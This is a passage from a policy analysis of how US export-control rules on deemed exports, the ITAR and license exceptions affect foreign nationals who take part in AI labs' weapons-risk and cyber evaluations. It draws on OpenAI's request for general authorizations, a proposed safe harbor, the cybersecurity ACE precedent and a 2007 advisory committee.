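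The status of the case in December 2026 is unclear because there appears to be no public report of a ruling, settlement or dismissal. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, but they sometimes let the case continue if the government could easily reissue the order. Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal would help Legion argue that the government could.

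### Federal measures since June

Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models. No federal measure reported since then appears to address whether foreign employees of an AI laboratory may use or test its models. The framework for voluntary testing might address this, but The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

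The closest BIS has come is an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control number for model weights. Because the Commerce Control List no longer has an entry written for weights, a foreign engineer who works with them shouldn't need a license on that ground, but BIS could still impose a requirement by letter, as it did in June.

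The November rule also covers remote access, but to chips rather than models. BIS now requires a license to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of these countries. An American laboratory doesn't come under this test just because it employs a Chinese citizen.

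BIS based this license requirement on the transfer of hardware, so it didn't need to claim, as Lutnick did in his letter, that using a system remotely is itself an export. This approach is easier to reconcile with the bureau's older advisory opinions, though Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains contestable statements about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal.

The rule adds license requirements for advanced chips and related technology going to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. A laboratory that designs its own chips should check whether the rule affects its engineers from those countries, but the rule doesn't concern people who test models. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and an AI company could submit one asking whether the bureau still regards a foreign employee's use of a model as a deemed export.

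## OpenAI's request for a general authorization

Seven months before Commerce issued its order against Anthropic, OpenAI asked the government for nearly the opposite. In a letter dated October 27, 2025, the company's chief global affairs officer asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to remove "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" (Lehane, 2025). Lehane wanted BIS and DDTC to issue general authorizations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work, or to confirm that companies don't need them. The request covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains". Either step would let companies test with "vetted personnel" without a long wait for licenses.

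The request is one bullet point in an 11-page letter that is mostly about electricity supply. Lehane doesn't explain who would vet the personnel, what the vetting would involve, which nationalities could take part, or how a company would protect the information. He is more careful in the next bullet point, where he asks the Justice Department to give immunity to companies that test models for child safety risks, and offers strict containment and outside approval of the testing protocols in return. OpenAI could have offered similar conditions for weapons-risk tests.

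Even if BIS and DDTC granted everything OpenAI asked for, some nuclear work would still need permission under Part 810 or the rules on Restricted Data. The Energy Department administers both, and Lehane's request doesn't mention that department.

### A narrower proposal

Five weeks after the letter, Bloomfield and colleagues published a more detailed plan with two steps. In the first, BIS and DDTC would issue guidance to confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve national security, explain which licenses suit them, and promise to answer applications within a fixed time.

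The agencies would then create a safe harbor, made up of a license exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the ITAR. Approved organizations could use it to test with foreign specialists without applying for each person. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest four possible conditions:

- The foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organization has biosecurity protocols and screens its personnel.
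- It keeps records of its evaluations for the government to review.
- It undergoes periodic audits.

They also want the agencies to deal with chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, because companies usually run these alongside the biological ones.

The table shows what the safe harbor would probably change for the San Francisco team of five.

| Team member | Production information on most listed agents (EAR) | Transcript about an agent altered for military use (ITAR) |
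|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No license now, so no change | No license now, so no change |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa | No license now, so no change | Would no longer need a license |
| British citizen on a work visa, also Iranian | No license now, so no change | Probably excluded, because DDTC also counts Iran |
| Indian citizen on a work visa | No license now, so no change | Depends on whether DDTC lists India as low-risk |
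| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Probably excluded, so still needs a license | Probably excluded |

The EAR exception would therefore do little for this team, because nationals of Australia Group countries can already read most of the material. It would help mainly with the two toxins under the strictest Commerce controls, and with specialists from friendly countries outside the group, such as Israel or Singapore.

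The ITAR exemption would make more difference but would be harder to get. The State Department has excluded chemical and biological agents from its exemptions for Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. Bloomfield and colleagues are in effect asking the department to trust an AI company's Canadian evaluator with information that a Canadian defense contractor can't receive without a license.

OpenAI's request could go further if "vetted personnel" can include people of any nationality, because the Chinese evaluator on a work visa might then qualify too. Otherwise, the request is much closer to the narrower plan.

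### Whether the government has answered

The White House, BIS and DDTC do not appear to have replied publicly as of December 2026. Neither BIS nor DDTC seems to have published guidance on weapons-risk evaluations, or to have granted or refused a general authorization.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have addressed OpenAI's request in November 2026, when it issued its new rule on AI chips. Its summary of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), discusses chips, data centers and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, but not safety testing. The June order against Anthropic had tightened restrictions.

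The White House's unreleased framework for testing new models might address the question. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a title on the governance of frontier AI. Whatever the final bill contains, a discussion draft does not authorize companies to share files.

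### How BIS made room for cybersecurity research

BIS has relaxed its rules for safety work before, in cybersecurity. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control the tools that create, direct or deliver "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. Intrusion software is, roughly, software designed to get past a computer's defenses and then take data or change how a program runs.

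BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters warned that the controls would cover more than the government intended and would burden legitimate business with license applications. Many also thought that the control on technology for developing intrusion software "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". People who defend computers have to study attacks, and often do so with colleagues in other countries.

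The government dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members. The members agreed on changes in December 2017, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted in an interim rule in October 2021. BIS issued its final version, *Information Security Controls*, in May 2022. The result consists of an exclusion and a license exception.

The exclusion removes technology from the relevant control entry when people exchange it for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) quotes the definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people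 responsible for dealing with it. The exclusion applies no matter who receives the technology, even a foreign government, but it doesn't cover software. BIS kept the power to ask for information about exchanges that rely on the exclusion.

License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) covers more. It applies to software and equipment as well as technology, and the exporter doesn't have to be fixing anything. The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, has four main limits:

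- Nobody can use ACE for a country in Group E:1 or E:2, or for its nationals. These groups cover countries that the United States embargoes or considers sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran.
- ACE generally excludes the governments of Group D countries, which include China, and anyone acting on their behalf. There are narrow exceptions for police, courts and national incident response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
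- It also generally excludes private recipients located in some Group D countries, again including China. BIS makes exceptions for certain recipients, such as banks and hospitals, and for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
- It doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission.

The limit on private recipients doesn't apply to deemed exports. A Chinese citizen who works for a private company in San Francisco can therefore receive controlled attack code under ACE, although the company couldn't normally send the same code to a private firm in Shanghai. The same employee needs an individual license to receive information about most listed pathogens.

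### What the cyber rules permit in an AI evaluation

Under these rules, all five members of the San Francisco team could see the material from an ordinary cyber evaluation. The member with British and Iranian citizenship qualifies because BIS considers only the most recent citizenship, which is British. If the Iranian citizenship were more recent, this person would not qualify under ACE.

| Situation | Likely position under the EAR |
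|---|---|
| An evaluator works with a software maker to fix a real flaw that the model found | The exclusion covers the technology they exchange |
| The Chinese evaluator on a work visa reads source code for a controlled attack tool written by the model | ACE, unless the evaluator is acting for a government |
| An Iranian citizen on a work visa reads the same code | License |
| The company sends the code to the British government's AI testing institute | ACE |
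| The company sends the code to a private contractor in Shanghai | License, unless the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Testers plan to use the tool on a live website without its owner's permission | ACE doesn't apply |

The exclusion alone would not cover most AI testing. In a typical cyber evaluation, a model attacks a practice network with flaws the testers already know about. Nobody is trying to fix the network, so explaining the attack to a colleague isn't vulnerability disclosure. ACE fills this gap because it doesn't require a defensive purpose.

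Companies still have to classify their tools. A tool with certain encryption functions may come under BIS's separate encryption rules, and some software designed for intelligence work remains under the ITAR. The details are complicated enough that the FAQ from Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) has at least 30 items, including several on tools for testing a network's defenses.

The cyber rules are a useful precedent because BIS authorized a type of work in advance instead of approving each person. But the final rule came seven years after the 2015 proposal. Cybersecurity researchers could tolerate the wait because most of the controls they objected to weren't yet in force in the United States. A similar wait would be harder for biology evaluators, who are already subject to the controls they want BIS and DDTC to relax.

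The comparison is weaker when it comes to the harm a leak could do. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and customers install the update, instructions for exploiting it lose most of their value. A pathogen has no comparable update, and a vaccine can take years. BIS could reasonably trust a Chinese citizen in California with attack code and still want to review the same person before a company gives them a method for producing a dangerous virus.

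### How much the rules impede testing

Nobody appears to have counted the evaluations delayed, tests dropped, or experts left out because of export rules. Lehane mentions a "lengthy license approval process" but doesn't name a test affected by it.

Bloomfield and colleagues rightly point out that some evaluators need licenses and that BIS's average license processing time, 62 days in 2025, is longer than many tests. They worry that companies will respond by using only US persons or by testing less. They cite OpenAI's letter as evidence that the obstacles "appear to pose genuine operational challenges". But the letter is only one company's assertion, and OpenAI would benefit from less paperwork even if its tests did not improve.

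There is also some evidence that the rules haven't stopped testing altogether. According to the same article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models had advanced biological abilities, which they could hardly have known without testing. To show how much foreign experts contribute, Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* by experts at American, British and Swiss institutions, who found and helped fix weaknesses in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The paper also shows that an international team could finish work of this kind under the present rules, although Bloomfield and colleagues don't explain whether the team needed any licenses.

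The best-documented delay, described in *Export Controls* (2011) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, comes from outside AI. The National Institutes of Health applied for 37 deemed export licenses because of Commerce's guidance on what counts as technology for the "use" of an item. Commerce processed the applications over 17 months, then told the institutes that they no longer needed to apply for such licenses, although the definition of "use" technology hadn't changed. This supports the part of OpenAI's request that asks the agencies to confirm when no authorization is necessary, since a clear answer at the start would have saved both Commerce and the institutes the work. But GAO doesn't report that any research stopped.

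The June 2026 order cut off the British institute's access to Anthropic's models partway through an evaluation. The order was an emergency measure against one company, not a slow license application. A general authorization might not have prevented the interruption, since Commerce could presumably have overridden the authorization in the same letter.

The lack of examples is only weak evidence that there is no problem. A company that shared controlled transcripts without a license has a strong reason not to disclose it. A manager who leaves an Indian biologist off a project to avoid legal trouble probably won't record the reason. The published test results also won't show what that biologist would have noticed.

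OpenAI could make a stronger case without revealing anything about weapons. It could publish how many foreign persons work on its evaluations, how many licenses it has applied for, how long the decisions took, and how often it withheld a transcript from someone qualified to judge it. If the numbers were small, guidance and faster licensing might be enough.

### The case for caution

A general authorization would remove a government check on the foreign national. When BIS receives a license application, it can consult the Defense, State and Energy Departments, and the FBI checks its records if Commerce asks. These agencies may know something about the person that an employer couldn't find out. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government might not learn the person's name before the company shared the information.

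The information is also unusually dangerous. An evaluation team collects the most harmful answers it can get from a model, which makes its files attractive to a foreign intelligence service. Revoking a dishonest employee's password doesn't take back what the employee has already read. Even if nearly all foreign evaluators are trustworthy, the harm from a single serious leak could outweigh the benefit of the weeks that the other evaluators saved.

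GAO found that foreign nationals had gained unauthorized access to controlled technology inside the United States. It cited a senior counterintelligence official who testified in 2005 that people who weren't known intelligence officers did much of the spying on American technology. The official also admitted that the government had limited insight into foreign intelligence operations in the country. From fiscal 2004 to 2009, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for unauthorized releases to people from 25 countries.

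GAO also compared licenses with visas. Over the same six years, the government approved about 1.05 million specialty-occupation visas in high-technology fields for nationals of 13 countries of concern. Commerce issued deemed export licenses for about 3,200 people from those countries, or roughly one for every 330 visas. This gap doesn't measure violations, because most jobs in these fields may involve no controlled technology. GAO recommended that Commerce assess how many of the visa holders should have had licenses, perhaps by reviewing a sample.

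Commerce never carried out that recommendation. GAO's page for *Export Controls* (2011) lists it as closed and not implemented, along with another that Commerce report to Congress on its progress. So the government doesn't know how much controlled technology leaks through deemed exports, and it also doesn't know how much testing the rules prevent.

Weak supervision is a particular problem for a safe harbor. GAO found that Commerce started a program in fiscal 2006 to monitor whether license holders followed their security conditions, but ended it after fiscal 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. According to GAO's follow-up, Commerce later took action to set up a monitoring program. But BIS has since lost staff, and the audits that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would offer no protection if BIS had no one to carry them out.

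If an authorization covered anything "related to AI safety work", as Lehane puts it, a company might also use it for ordinary product development. Developers test a model's biology knowledge to improve the model as well as to make it safe, and often the same people do both. The agencies would need to define the covered work as carefully as BIS defined vulnerability disclosure.

Liability is another reason for the government to be careful about how it grants the request. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a company has a reason to test a model before release if it may be liable for the model's answers. A license exception would preserve that incentive, because the information would remain controlled and only the testers would have permission to share it. But if BIS and DDTC told OpenAI that it needed no authorization because a model's answers aren't controlled, the company could give the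 same answers to the public without breaking export law, so it would have one less reason to test for them.

The evidence so far supports written guidance and fixed response times, neither of which would give any foreign person new access. An ITAR exemption for screened evaluators from a few allied countries is also reasonable if the companies keep records and DDTC has the staff to check them. A general authorization for any nationality would need much better evidence than the one bullet point offered for it.

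### The 2007 proposal to rely on trusted organizations

The Commerce Department received a plan for a similar reform in 2007. It had asked the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, an independent group of executives, academics and former officials, to review the deemed export rule. In *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), the committee unanimously recommended replacing the licensing process.

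The committee thought the government was controlling too much and checking people too superficially. Companies and universities submitted about 900 applications a year. Three companies accounted for 54 percent of recent applications, which suggested that many other employers didn't know about the rule or had found ways around it. The government approved about 85 percent, returned most of the rest, and rejected only 24 in five years. OpenAI could cite these figures to argue that individual review rarely changes the result. But employers may not apply for people they expect the government to reject, and GAO found that almost all approved licenses came with security conditions.

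The committee wanted the government to consider a person's country of birth, earlier countries of residence, current citizenship, and past and present activities, instead of relying on their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. It compared somebody who grew up in Iran and only recently became British with somebody who moved from Iran to Britain shortly after birth. BIS treats both as British. Under the committee's plan, the San Francisco team member who holds both British and Iranian citizenship might face more questions than now under the EAR, but would be assessed more fairly than under the ITAR, where any Iranian citizenship leads to a policy of denial.

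Burns (2007), writing on a blog about export law, noted that the committee didn't make clear in this proposal whether green-card holders would remain exempt or whether their birthplace could count against them. The Chinese citizen with a green card, who can read every export-controlled file today, might have lost that access.

The committee also proposed a category of "Trusted Entities". Companies and universities that met certain standards could share controlled information among their own staff without separate licenses, and the staff would sign agreements not to pass it on. This resembles OpenAI's request, except that the government could still review individuals. The organization would submit each person's name, and the person would be approved automatically after 30 days unless officials objected or extended the review. A company that applied for its Chinese evaluator on March 1 would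 normally have an answer by March 31, about a month sooner than BIS's 2025 average but still two days after the planned release.

The committee's arrangement would have let trusted organizations share only unclassified information without "a truly significant military consequence". Routine transcripts might have qualified, but a workable method for altering a pathogen for military use surely would not have. An evaluation team needs its experts most for answers of that kind.

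The committee noted that the United States was the only member of the international export control groups with a formal licensing system for deemed exports. The US government could therefore change the rule without negotiating with other members, as it had to for the intrusion software controls. This is still relevant to OpenAI's request, at least for foreign staff inside the United States.

At first the government seemed receptive. In February 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *U.S. Commerce Department Announces Steps to Implement Deemed Export Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2008) that it had finished reviewing the proposals and was working on them with the Defense, State and Energy Departments. Physics Today ran an article at the time titled *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*. But nine days after the announcement, 12 business organizations, including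 the NFTC, questioned whether the recommendations were practical (NFTC, 2008).

BIS added neither of the committee's main ideas to the deemed export rule. It still looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and American companies need deemed export licenses to share controlled information with foreign staff if exporting it to their countries would require a license.
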